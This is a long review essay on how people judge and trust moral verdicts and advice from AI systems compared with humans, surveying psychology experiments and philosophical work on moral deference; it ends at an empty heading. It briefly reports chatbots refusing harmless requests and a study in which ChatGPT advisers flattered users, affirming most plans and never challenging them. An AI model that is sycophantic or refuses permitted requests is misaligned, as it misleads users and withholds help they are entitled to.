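The machines in most of these experiments have little in common with the AI systems people use now. CompNet was a picture of a supercomputer with a caption. The computer that decided about Jason was an "autonomous statistics-based computer system", the insurer's algorithm was described only by its job, and the laboratory algorithm applied one rule once. Chatbots were already common when Myers and Everett did their research, but they deliberately avoided an interface like ChatGPT's so that participants would not think too much about tools not designed for ethical advice. They also acknowledge that what people say about an imaginary adviser may not match how they treat advice they actually receive.

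The belief that machines have no mind seems the least likely to carry over unchanged to large language models. Half of Bigman and Gray's questions about the parole computer concerned agency, including whether it could communicate with others and think things through. A large language model can converse and give reasons, so many people would presumably rate its agency above CompNet's 2.73, whatever is going on inside it. How much higher may depend on how it communicates. PsyPost's news report *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes participants who judged chatbots with different communication styles. When little was at stake, they saw a warm chatbot as more capable of moral emotions and generally more trustworthy. When a lot was at stake, they credited a competent-sounding one with more moral agency and emotional capacity, particularly if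 it recommended accepting harm to one person to save others. People's ratings of a machine's capacity to feel are evidently not fixed at 1.20 out of 5, and a utilitarian recommendation does not always count against the machine that makes it.

The belief that machines follow rules should also be weaker for chatbots, since a chatbot can discuss an exception that no programmer foresaw. But Nyilasy and colleagues note that users regularly see chatbots refuse requests that break a predefined rule. Someone whose harmless question was refused has first-hand evidence that the machine cannot tell one case from another. A chatbot also comes close to being a machine that can respond to the particulars of a case. The experiment with the sliders did not include that option, so we can't know from its results whether workers would have paid for it.

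At least some people who have dealt with a recent AI system still expect machines to add up consequences. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants faced moral choices alongside either a group of people or an AI model, and afterwards discussed the experience. Some called the AI's decisions tyrannical and ruthless, and one guessed that it might have an instruction to "save as many people as possible". But another participant, whose AI had given reasons for its choices, had thought an act categorically wrong until the AI argued that the situation was ambiguous because everyone involved had been in the same position. In that case the AI did bring up a particular circumstance, which people say machines cannot do. These remarks come from a few individuals, so they don't show how common either reaction is.

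## Why people trust their own moral verdicts over a machine's

Some of the details that people expect a machine to miss are about themselves. A person can believe that a program would judge most people fairly well and still doubt that it would understand their own loyalties and scruples. Purcell and Bonnefon (2023), in *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, looked for this doubt by asking people about an AI that would score someone's character from their digital traces, rating traits such as generosity and sexism. Such ratings might one day appear on a CV or a dating profile.

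### Feeling too unusual to score

Purcell and Bonnefon claim that people accept moral scoring less when they expect it to be inaccurate. They also claim that people expect AI to misjudge them because they underestimate how many others share their moral outlook and believe that AI does badly with unusual people.

The evidence on accuracy comes from a representative British sample of 446 people, who considered AI scoring of 17 traits. In 40% of responses about moral traits, people called the scoring unacceptable, and in 26% they called it acceptable. The figures for non-moral traits such as extraversion and leadership were 35% and 29%, so much of the resistance seems to be to any scoring of personality from personal data. People who expected higher-quality scores found the scoring more acceptable, by about 0.3 points for each extra point of expected quality on a five-point scale. This is only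 a correlation, as with Bigman and Gray's ratings of perceived mind.

Purcell and Bonnefon tested whether people overestimate how unusual their morals are. They used two established questionnaires, with 30 questions in all, to sort people as high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority, which gives 16 possible profiles. Answers that 131,015 Americans had already given to the same questions, for a research project called Your Morals, showed how common each profile was. New participants saw their own profile, then an unlabelled bar chart of how common all 16 were, and guessed which bar was theirs. Of 495 people, 88% chose a bar that was too low, so they underestimated how common their profile was. Another 496 people, who could win a bonus for a correct guess, also underestimated.

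The 88% is a little less dramatic than it looks. Most people have one of the more common profiles, and someone with the most common profile cannot overestimate how common it is, so even people who chose bars at random would probably guess too low more often than not. The profiles are also very coarse, since two people who are both high on care and low on authority could disagree about the farmer who shot a stranger, or about whether to eat meat. Hardly anyone is rare when people are sorted into 16 profiles, but nearly everyone is when they are sorted by their exact answers to 30 questions. Participants may have been thinking of something closer to their exact answers, in which case their mistake was more about what the chart showed than about how unusual they are.

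Another 506 Americans rated whether AI would do better with typical or unique profiles. On a 100-point scale, their average answer was 17 points from the midpoint, toward "typical". Those who leaned further toward "typical" also expected AI to do worse with their own profile, but the link was weak. People who answered 10 points closer to "typical" rated how well AI would do with their own profile about 1.3 points lower, out of 100, on average.

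There is some evidence for each claim, but it comes from different people. Purcell and Bonnefon did not ask the people who guessed at bars what they thought of AI, or the people who rated AI how unusual they felt. The studies therefore don't show that anyone resists scoring *because* they feel special. They also didn't include a human scorer for comparison, and Purcell and Bonnefon are careful not to claim that people would mind a human scorer less.

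The earlier medical research that inspired theirs did better on both points. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less likely to use health care provided by an AI than by a human, and would pay less for it. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted the AI more. Longoni and colleagues call the underlying worry that AI will overlook a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances "uniqueness neglect". The worry disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalised, when the AI only supported a human clinician's decision, and when the patient was somebody else.

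The result about other patients suggests that people think standard treatment is fine for others because they see others as typical. If they thought AI was too crude to deal with individual differences, they should worry about its treatment of anyone.

Critics pointed out that people in the same data clearly preferred the AI when they knew it outperformed the human. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had never denied this, and that people weigh their dislike of medical AI against factors such as cost and performance. Bigman and Gray's participants did the same with the surgical computer, but a moral score has no obvious success rate for people to weigh against their dislike.

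### Liking the verdict first

Feeling unusual matters most when the machine is judging you, but when it judges somebody else, people's opinions about the case can also affect how they react. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) ran three online experiments, with 201, 301 and 302 participants, about AI systems that look for signs of prejudice in an organisation's decisions. In one story, a bank's AI reports that a loan manager has been rejecting same-sex couples unusually often. In another, an AI used by the courts reports that a judge has been ruling against polluting companies unusually often. Liu and Moore expected the loan manager's behaviour to bother liberals more and the judge's to bother conservatives more. Participants rated whether the person should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI's judgement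 and whether the AI was being fair.

Participants generally accepted the AI's verdicts, with average ratings between 3.4 and 3.9 out of 5 in the first two experiments, but acceptance depended partly on politics. In the first experiment, a participant who was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) more conservative than another would be about 0.16 standard deviations less willing to act on a verdict that suited liberals, and about 0.15 more willing to act on one that suited conservatives. The pattern was clear only for willingness to act in that experiment, but for all three ratings in the second. The third experiment measured attitudes to gay rights and environmental protection directly, and raised the stakes by asking whether the person should be suspended. The pattern appeared again for almost every rating.

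Liu and Moore predicted that conservatives would be more partisan than liberals. Liberals were more partisan in the first two experiments, but the comparison is weak because nearly 60% of the participants leaned left and only about 20% leaned right.

A person's general attitude to AI also mattered. In the third experiment, people who were positive about AI trusted the verdicts more and thought them fairer, but they were no more willing to act on them by suspending anybody.

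Liu and Moore point out that these reactions need not be biased, because an unusual record can have several explanations. Someone who believes that prejudice against gay couples is common will reasonably suspect prejudice at the bank, and someone who believes that polluters usually deserve to lose may conclude that the judge is simply a good one. The AI in these stories finds a statistical anomaly, and participants have to make most of the moral judgment themselves. Even so, the results count against the hope that an AI could mediate political disputes, since each side would be more willing to accept rulings in its own favor. Liu and Moore did not include a human auditor for comparison, and people are known to treat unwelcome information from humans in much the same way.

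### Cadets with a robot adviser

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a machine with a human. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a realistic command simulation with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a written wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers (about 4 million deaths).

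After each cadet answered, the assistant sent written advice to minimise total deaths, which meant letting the civilians die, and the cadet answered again. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths even though more soldiers would die, and the cadet gave a final answer.

The robot's first advice led about the same share of cadets to change their answer as the human's did, 20 of 41 (49%) compared with 10 of 21 (48%). But the groups are small, and the figures are compatible with a true difference of up to about 25 percentage points in either direction.

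Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again after the second advice, and 16 of them returned to their original answer. Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values. Some cadets' explanations fit that description, such as "This was my original answer." But the advice had also changed direction, so a cadet who followed the latest advice would have done the same. Six cadets who had not moved after the first advice moved after the second, and 19 of the 62 finished more protective of civilians than they had started, while one finished less protective. Since the typical cadet had initially leaned toward sparing civilians, the second advice may have been easier to accept, as with Liu and Moore's partisans. Giving half the cadets the advice in reverse order would have helped to distinguish between these possibilities.

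The cadets' remarks about robot and human advisers differed in a way that their choices did not. Several with a robot adviser denied that it had any moral authority. "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness," one wrote, and another did not "trust the morals of a computer". Others thought it useful for intelligence but not for advice. Cadets were no more respectful of human advisers (one wrote "He's an idiot", and another could not remember who the adviser was), but nobody questioned whether the humans could reason morally. Liu and Moore mention a similar result from an experiment by Aydin and Malle, in which human and AI legal advisers were equally persuasive but people trusted the humans more.

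### Advice from anyone

Half of the cadets ignored the first advice whoever gave it. This is ordinary behaviour. Psychologists usually study it with questions that have numerical answers, such as the year of a historical event. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The *weight of advice* is how far the participant moves, as a share of the distance to the adviser's answer:

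weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 1800, hears an adviser's guess of 1850 and settles on 1815 has given the advice a weight of 15 ÷ 50 = 0.3. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported average weights of about this size in 2000. If the adviser is as good a judge as you are and guessed independently, the weight should be about 0.5, because averaging the two guesses tends to cancel some of their errors. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that the average combines two habits, since many people ignore the advice completely and many others move halfway to the adviser's guess. The usual explanations for discounting advice are that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's, and that they think they are better judges.

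In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people making numerical estimates and forecasts gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's. If an experiment only lets people choose between their own verdict and a machine's, an apparent aversion to machines may therefore be attachment to their own opinion.

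People think especially highly of their own morality. In a study Nicholas Epley and David Dunning published in 2000, about 83% of students said they would buy a flower in a coming charity drive, and they guessed that 56% of their fellow students would. Only 43% did, so the students predicted their peers' actions more accurately than their own. Constantine Sedikides and colleagues found in 2014 that even convicted prisoners in England rated themselves as more moral, kinder and more honest than the average member of the public, though only equally law-abiding. In 2017 Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay compared different kinds of positive traits and found that people inflated their moral ones the most.

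People's belief that they are more moral than average may be partly reasonable, because people disagree about what being moral involves. A person who values loyalty and is loyal, and another who values fairness and is fair, can both be above average by their own standards. But anyone who holds this belief has a reason to discount any adviser, since they would expect an ordinary person's advice to usually be worse than their own judgment.

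Only part of the distrust described so far is therefore specific to AI. Uniqueness neglect is specific to AI, because Longoni and colleagues compared AI with human providers. So are the cadets' doubts about whether a computer can know right from wrong, and the tendency of Myers and Everett's participants to doubt that they would agree with an AI again. Discounting advice and overrating one's own morals are older and more general, and preferring verdicts that suit one's politics probably is too. It is unclear whether people would also feel too special for a human to score their morals.

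### The case for making up one's own mind

Discounting a good adviser is a mistake on a factual question, such as the date of a battle, but many philosophers think that moral questions are different. In their standard example, Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but comes to see that eating it raises a moral problem. She asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that it is wrong, and she believes this without thinking further. Nobody would object if she had asked the friend whether fish feel pain, but accepting the moral verdict this way strikes many people as odd. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral verdict given without reasons "pure" moral testimony.

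Alison Hills accepts that Eleanor may have gained moral knowledge, but says she lacks *moral understanding*, a grasp of why something is right or wrong. Hills defines this as a set of abilities. A person who understands why the farmer's shot was wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and reason from the facts to the verdict and back. They can also do this for a similar but not identical case. Someone who has only heard that the shot was wrong cannot tell whether it would still have been wrong if the stranger had raised a rifle. On this account, people who defer give up the ability to handle changed circumstances, which they say a machine lacks.

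This kind of understanding is like knowing how to swim, and people usually can't acquire it just by being told things. Hills thinks it matters because it helps people get later cases right and because it is necessary for what philosophers call *moral worth*, which an action has when someone does the right thing for the right reasons. Immanuel Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it because honesty is good for business. Hills adds a third, who does it because somebody said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well, but is responding to what somebody said rather than to whatever makes cheating wrong.

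Hills thinks that deferring to someone else's moral judgment is usually less than ideal but sometimes perfectly acceptable. Some people would do better to find a reliable adviser and do as they are told, just as someone who can't stop after one glass of wine would be unwise to copy a temperate person by having one. Karen Jones describes a man called Peter who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. When the women he knows call a man sexist and Peter can't see why, Jones thinks he should take their word for it.

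Sarah McGrath sees the oddness of moral deference as a puzzle for anyone who believes in moral facts. If such facts exist and some are hard to discover, consulting an expert on them should seem no stranger than consulting a geographer. She has suggested that one difficulty is identifying the experts. You can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but you can check someone's moral verdicts only by using your own moral judgement. Her main explanation is close to Hills's. In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference* (2026), the abstract of a recent talk, McGrath maintains that a person who defers cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

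### Replies from Sliwa and Enoch

Paulina Sliwa thinks that strange examples have misled philosophers. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) begins with ordinary ones. A couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. A journalist leaving for a war zone wonders whether an evasive answer to her family would be a lie. In each case, they ask a friend with good judgement and follow the advice, and nobody finds this disturbing.

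The couple have two good reasons to ask someone else. The first is that they may be biased. They will have to pay for whatever their parents don't, so it suits them to conclude that asking for more is fair. Knowing this does not help them much, because they cannot tell how much it has affected their thinking and might overcorrect. The second is that some people are better at seeing particular moral distinctions. Sliwa compares this to reading X-rays, where doctors learn to tell a sign of disease from a meaningless blotch by seeing many cases. Someone who grew up with several siblings may be quicker to notice unfairness.

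Hills had tried to separate such cases from Eleanor's by distinguishing advice, which you assess for yourself, from testimony, which you just accept. Sliwa answers that further reflection may make a biased person's judgment worse, since it gives them another chance to argue themselves into what they want. And nobody accepts testimony blindly outside ethics either. If a normally reliable doctor recommended a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, the patient would have good reason to question it.

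Sliwa thinks other features of the odd cases explain what is wrong in them. In one of the philosophers' examples, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save a drowning child. It is appalling that he doesn't know, but given that he doesn't, calling the friend is the best thing he can do. Eleanor's question is controversial. Plenty of thoughtful and generally reliable people would have given her the opposite answer, so one friend's opinion doesn't settle it, just as one expert's opinion wouldn't settle whether a disputed painting is a Monet. Other people ask for moral advice so that they can blame somebody else later, which would be just as bad if a laboratory assistant did it when worried about a mistake in the data.

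Sliwa's answer to McGrath's point about experts seems to me the most damaging of these replies when applied to Eleanor. Eleanor cannot independently check her own moral reliability either, so if the lack of a check is a reason to distrust her friend, it is an equally good reason to distrust herself. Hills agrees that general doubts about reliability cannot explain why people think it important to decide for themselves. She also grants that ignorance, controversy and bad motives explain some of the oddness, but leaves open whether they explain all of it.

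David Enoch goes further than Sliwa, arguing in *A defense of moral deference* (2014) that deferring is sometimes a duty. Suppose you get some kind of moral question right 70% of the time and your friend gets it right 90% of the time. If you disagree and you follow your own view, you accept a higher risk of doing wrong than you need to. Enoch holds that we ought to minimise that risk, other things being equal, and so ought sometimes to defer. Hills could reply that understanding is one of those other things. But it is hard to believe that a person's interest in understanding outweighs much risk of seriously wronging somebody else.

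Unlike Sliwa, Enoch thinks there is something "fishy" about deferring, even when it is right. He traces this to the emotions that normally go with moral judgement, which are about particular things. A good person who pulls a child out of a lake cares about the child, whereas someone acting on a friend's word may care only about doing whatever is right. Enoch adds that the same unease arises with any opaque evidence, which shows that an act is wrong but not why. On this view, the unease comes from the missing reasons and would disappear if the friend gave them in a way that Eleanor could understand. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when the speaker and the listener work at it together.

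Other philosophers doubt that the oddness of moral deference reveals anything deep. In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Cory Davia and Michele Palmira explain it as the oddness of deferring to an equal, someone no more likely to be right than you are. People rate their own morals so highly that they will rarely think anyone they meet is more than an equal. McGrath reports that Timothy Williamson attributes the feeling to a local cultural taste for autonomy. *Doubting Deference* raises six worries about using people's reactions to deference as evidence about morality. In *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, Jones (2025) thinks even the extreme view in the title deserves to be taken seriously.

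Sliwa and Enoch make the stronger case, that deferring on moral questions is permissible, and the psychology supports them. People who predict other people's generosity better than their own have no good reason to assume that their own verdict is the safest, especially when they have something to gain. Hills is right that a verdict without an explanation leaves a person badly prepared for the next case. That is a good reason to want explanations and to keep practising moral judgment, but a much weaker reason to reject a verdict that is likely to be correct.

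### When the adviser is a machine

Most of this literature is about deferring to other people, such as friends and rabbis, but a few philosophers have discussed machines. Robert Howell imagined an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions. He accepts that its users could gain knowledge and act rightly, but thinks the problem lies in their characters. In his view, a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together, while somebody who has looked up the answer may know they should give to the needy and feel no inclination to do it. Hills replies that this can happen however people arrive at a moral belief, and that a true belief from a reliable source could be the first step toward acquiring the feelings and motives that fit it. McGrath uses cases with artificial moral advisers to test rival explanations, and thinks hers handles them better than the view that deferring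 makes a person inauthentic.

These objections apply to taking any moral verdict on trust, whether it comes from a wise friend or an app. They can support someone who wants to think through every moral question personally. Someone who would accept a friend's verdict but refuse the same verdict from a machine needs a separate reason to think the machine is less reliable or worse at explaining itself.

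Landes, Voinea and Uszkai worry that people who get moral advice from machines will lose their moral skills. They argue that AI advisers should inspire people to act morally instead of telling them what to do, because instructions do little to motivate people. Such advisers would address much of Hills's concern. They would be less useful to the couple planning their wedding, who already want to do the right thing and need someone with no stake in the answer to tell them what it is.

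## How people respond to AI moral advice once they have it

Studies of AI moral advice that seem to contradict each other have often measured different things. The couple planning their wedding, for example, might say they would rather ask a friend than a chatbot, find the chatbot's answer more helpful when they read both, and then do what they had already intended. A researcher could conclude that they were hostile to AI, friendly to it or indifferent, depending on which of these responses the researcher measured.

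### Four measures

*Stated preference* is which adviser people say they would choose, usually before they have seen any advice. *Blind quality* is how good they find advice when they don't know who wrote it. *Labelled agreement* is how far they accept advice they believe came from an AI. *Change of decision* is how much the advice changes their own answer. An adviser can do well on one measure and badly on another without anyone being inconsistent. For example, someone may think the advice is excellent but not change their decision because they had already thought of everything in it.

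The weight of advice measures change of decision, but it needs answers on a scale. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used a slider. In one of their dilemmas, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would fetch $300 online. The slider ran from −50 (take the better offer) to 50 (keep the promise). In one experiment with dilemmas of this kind, participants averaged 25.3 before a chatbot recommended the selfish option and 16.9 afterwards, leaving aside a group who got absurd advice. If the recommendation counts as −50, its weight was:

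(16.9 − 25.3) ÷ (−50 − 25.3) = 0.11

This weight is well below the 0.3 or so typical for factual estimates, but it depends on how participants interpreted the chatbot's advice, because the chatbot never gave a number. If they read the advice as −20, the weight was nearly 0.19. Researchers who use yes-or-no verdicts can't calculate a weight, because there is no distance to divide by, so they can only count how many people switch.

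### GPT-4 against a newspaper's ethicist

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared his answers with those of GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. The researchers used 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so that Appiah's replies would not be in its training data. They also gave the model one of his other answers as an example of his style.

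In a pilot study, 187 people judged moral advice from GPT-4 and from a professional without knowing who had written it. Some rated one piece of advice at a time and found the two sources about equally useful. Others compared both answers and picked GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time. Most of that lead came from members of the public recruited online, who picked GPT-4 59.6% of the time. A panel of academics and clergy picked it 55.5% of the time and business students 51.3%, neither clearly different from an even split. Only 11 of the academics and clergy made these comparisons. The results suggest that people found GPT-4's advice about as good as a professional's, though their judgments of usefulness may partly reflect how well the advice was written.

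The main experiment had 642 participants, who each considered five of the dilemmas under one of three conditions.

| What participants saw | What they chose between | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Getting advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both answers, with their sources | Which answer was more useful | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both answers, without their sources | Which answer was more useful | 53.7% |

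*How often participants chose the AI in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues.*

The bottom two rows isolate the effect of showing the source, because participants read the same answers and faced the same question. GPT-4's figure was about 7 percentage points lower when participants knew the source. They also rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on a seven-point scale when the sources were visible. When the sources were hidden, they rated GPT-4's advice 0.11 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

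The 19-point rise between the top two rows is harder to interpret because the question changed from whose advice people would prefer to which answer was more useful, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. Someone could easily find the chatbot's answer more useful and still want to hear from a person. The researchers expected people to view AI advice more favorably once they saw how good it was, and this probably explains some of the rise.

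In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read both answers chose the AI less often than other people did beforehand. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as one about moving somebody's unattended beach gear. Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

### Guessing who wrote it

People often read moral opinions online without knowing whether a person wrote them. In Garcia, Qian and Palminteri's *A moral Turing test* (2026), 230 participants read answers to 60 scenarios, written either by people or by models from the GPT-3.5 family, which are now several generations old. Some scenarios had no moral stakes. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway train, or "personal" ones, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop the train. Participants guessed whether a person or a model had written each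 answer, with a small bonus for being right, and said whether they agreed with its verdict and its reasons.

Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one, compared with 50% by chance. Longer answers, perfect spelling and not using "I" made people suspect a machine. When the researchers had an AI shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors, participants guessed less accurately, and were right less than 60% of the time on the personal dilemmas.

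Participants agreed more with the human writers on non-moral questions, more with the AI on personal dilemmas, and about equally with both on impersonal ones, so they had no general preference for human answers. On the personal dilemmas, the newer model endorsed killing less often than the human writers did, so participants may have liked its verdicts more than its reasoning. Similarly, Myers and Everett's participants most trusted an adviser who always rejected killing.

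Participants tended to agree less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who actually wrote them. The gap was 0.67 standard deviations for scenarios without moral stakes, 0.31 for impersonal dilemmas and 0.50 for personal ones, although the gap for personal dilemmas was not significant with the newer model. Garcia and colleagues see this as a bias against AI. But they measured participants' beliefs about the source and did not assign them, so participants may have attributed answers to an AI because they disliked them.

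Some of their other results make this more plausible. Words about costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", predicted disagreement. In the answers with added typing errors, such words also made participants suspect an AI, even though the models were no more utilitarian than the human writers. People who expect machines to count lives may disagree with an answer that does so and also assume a machine wrote it. The labels in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues are better evidence, because the researchers decided who saw them. Their effect on ratings was only about 0.25 standard deviations.

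### Whether the label changes decisions

In their first experiment, Landes and colleagues gave 189 people in Britain advice on everyday dilemmas like the one about the laptop. An AI wrote all of the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from Frederick Shields, who "holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants rated Shields more reliable than ChatGPT, at 57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100.

His supposed expertise did not make him noticeably more persuasive. People who read generous advice gave answers roughly 13 to 15 points more generous than people who read selfish advice, whichever name was on it. This is limited evidence that the two names were equally persuasive, because the estimated difference between them is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction, nearly as large as the effect of the advice.

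Other studies have reached the same conclusion, though, including the small one with military cadets and a robot. In four studies for a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how persuasive AI and human moral advisers were, even when people were revising a decision they had already made. People who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their decision. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that participants in 12 countries (6,896 people in total) trusted human advisers more but still tended to move toward the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to moral rules instead of the greater good.

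An adviser's record also mattered little. In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, 490 people first tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. When one user asked the useless version how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated this version far lower than the helpful one. But when it then gave sensible advice, prepared by the researchers, about the laptop or a used car, people changed their judgments about as much as they did for the helpful version.

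This seems to contradict the forecasting experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name, in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The results probably differ because a forecast is just a number, so people have to judge it mostly by its source's record. With a paragraph of moral advice, people can consider whether the advice itself seems sensible, and they appear to judge each piece separately.

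### Whether reasons help

If people judge each piece of advice separately, good reasons ought to make it more persuasive. The experiments disagree about this.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, participants in Russia answered 18 runaway-train dilemmas after hearing other answers. They were split into three groups of about 41. One group heard from six apparent fellow participants, another from an AI that gave only its answer, and the third from an AI that added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers they heard deliberately went against the usual opinion. The study scored how far participants' answers were from the ones they heard, so a lower score meant more conformity. The average was 1.56 with the AI that gave no reasons, 1.23 with the AI that did, and 1.12 with the human group. Adding reasons had a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) and made the AI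 about as influential as a unanimous group of people.

Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group whose AI gave reasons. People seem to have gone along with the human majority to avoid standing out, while those who followed the AI mostly believed the answers they gave.

The finding that reasons helped may be right, but the size of the effect is hard to trust. The "AI" was a hidden experimenter playing recordings in a robotic voice. The paper is also inconsistent about what participants heard. It describes the answers as following moral rules against harm, but later says that the AI's reasoning pushed people in a utilitarian direction. Its measure of conformity takes the "predicted" answers from a control group who heard no advice, so, taken literally, staying close to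 those answers would be a sign of independence.

Landes and colleagues tested whether giving reasons made a written chatbot's advice more persuasive to 663 people. For some participants, the chatbot backed its selfish recommendation with ordinary reasons, such as the value of the extra money. For others, it made the recommendation and restated the dilemma instead of giving reasons. A third group got absurd reasons, including that laptops may become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price. Ordinary reasons swayed people no more than restating the dilemma did. Absurd reasons pushed people away from the recommendation, making their answers about 7 points more generous. Participants rated the chatbot most trustworthy when it gave ordinary reasons, so they did notice them. Landes and colleagues also cite an experiment by Krügel and colleagues, who used a screenshot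 of ChatGPT and likewise found that a short justification had no added effect.

The difference may lie in how the advice sounded without reasons. Listeners have little evidence that a robotic voice has understood the question if it only says whom to sacrifice. An accurate restatement of the dilemma gives them some evidence, even if it contains no argument. Landes and colleagues think people check whether advice seems "good enough" and then defer to it. If so, a reason helps mainly by reassuring people that the adviser is competent. This would worry Hills, because people who use reasons this way can accept a verdict without learning why it is right. Krügel and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, unless people already think ChatGPT is competent.

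### A conversation about real money

Most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice have a conversation with it, and they may have a personal stake in the decision. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to these conditions. Participants decided how to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

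Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (by 0.92 standard deviations), much more rational (0.98) and much more convincing (0.91). They also rated it as more *sycophantic* (0.63), meaning inclined to agree with and reassure them. This is consistent with the transcripts, in which the researchers found that 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was planning, compared with 47% of the human ones. Human advisers rarely challenged people openly (3%), and the AI never did.

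Myers and Everett's participants trusted the AI less than the human when both gave the same advice. In this experiment, the advice differed too. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, gave more facts about the charity, and was more likely to explain its recommendations. The human advisers were participants with no particular expertise, so they were easier to outdo than Appiah or a philosopher with a doctorate. A modest preference for human advisers can disappear when the AI is more helpful. Over a third of the people who chatted with a human doubted that their adviser was human, but excluding them made little difference to the results.

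None of this had a detectable effect on donations. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. In the two groups with advisers, the amount people planned to give before the chat very strongly predicted what they gave after it.

Maier and colleagues suggest that donations stayed the same because AI and human advisers gave similar advice. When advisers named a figure, the AI's averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it adapted to the person it was talking to. This is a kind of sensitivity to circumstances, though not the kind people usually mean when they say that machines lack it.

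The advice may also have influenced people without the experiment detecting it. Even people who trust an adviser will change their donation little if it recommends roughly what they already planned to give. With a weight of advice of 0.3, someone who planned to give £26 and heard a suggestion of £37 would give about £3 more. The experiment could easily have missed a change of that size, because the average donation in each group was uncertain by about £4 and over a third of the AI advisers never named a figure.

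People may trust an adviser partly because it agrees with them. Participants who found an adviser more sycophantic, whether human or AI, also tended to find it less manipulative, with correlations of about −0.4. Similarly, Liu and Moore found that people trust an AI more when its verdict suits their politics, but a chatbot can also adjust its verdict to suit the user during the conversation.

### An unkind act that may be fair

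People may be more willing to accept an AI's moral judgment when they have no firm judgment of their own. One such case is refusing to help somebody who is known for not helping others. Theories of cooperation often count this refusal as good because it discourages people from taking help without giving any, but participants in Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani's *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (2020) judged it neither good nor bad.

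*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments in which a manager judges an employee who refuses to help a selfish colleague. In the first, participants saw one manager's verdict, and whether the manager was a human or an AI made no significant difference. In the second, participants saw two managers who disagreed. Participants preferred the AI's verdict when it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. They had no clear preference when the AI condemned the refusal and the human approved, or when the managers were both human or both AIs.

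The researchers suggest that a human who approves of the refusal seems to endorse revenge, while an AI seems to apply an impersonal rule. But they did not measure what participants thought of the managers' motives, and the result may have a simpler explanation. Participants in the first experiment were slightly less accepting of negative verdicts. If people slightly prefer approval and also slightly prefer the AI, the two preferences add up when the AI approves and cancel out when it condemns. Under either explanation, resistance to AI had disappeared in a case where people were unsure of the answer, which is when they have most reason to ask for advice.

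### Religious people and chatbots

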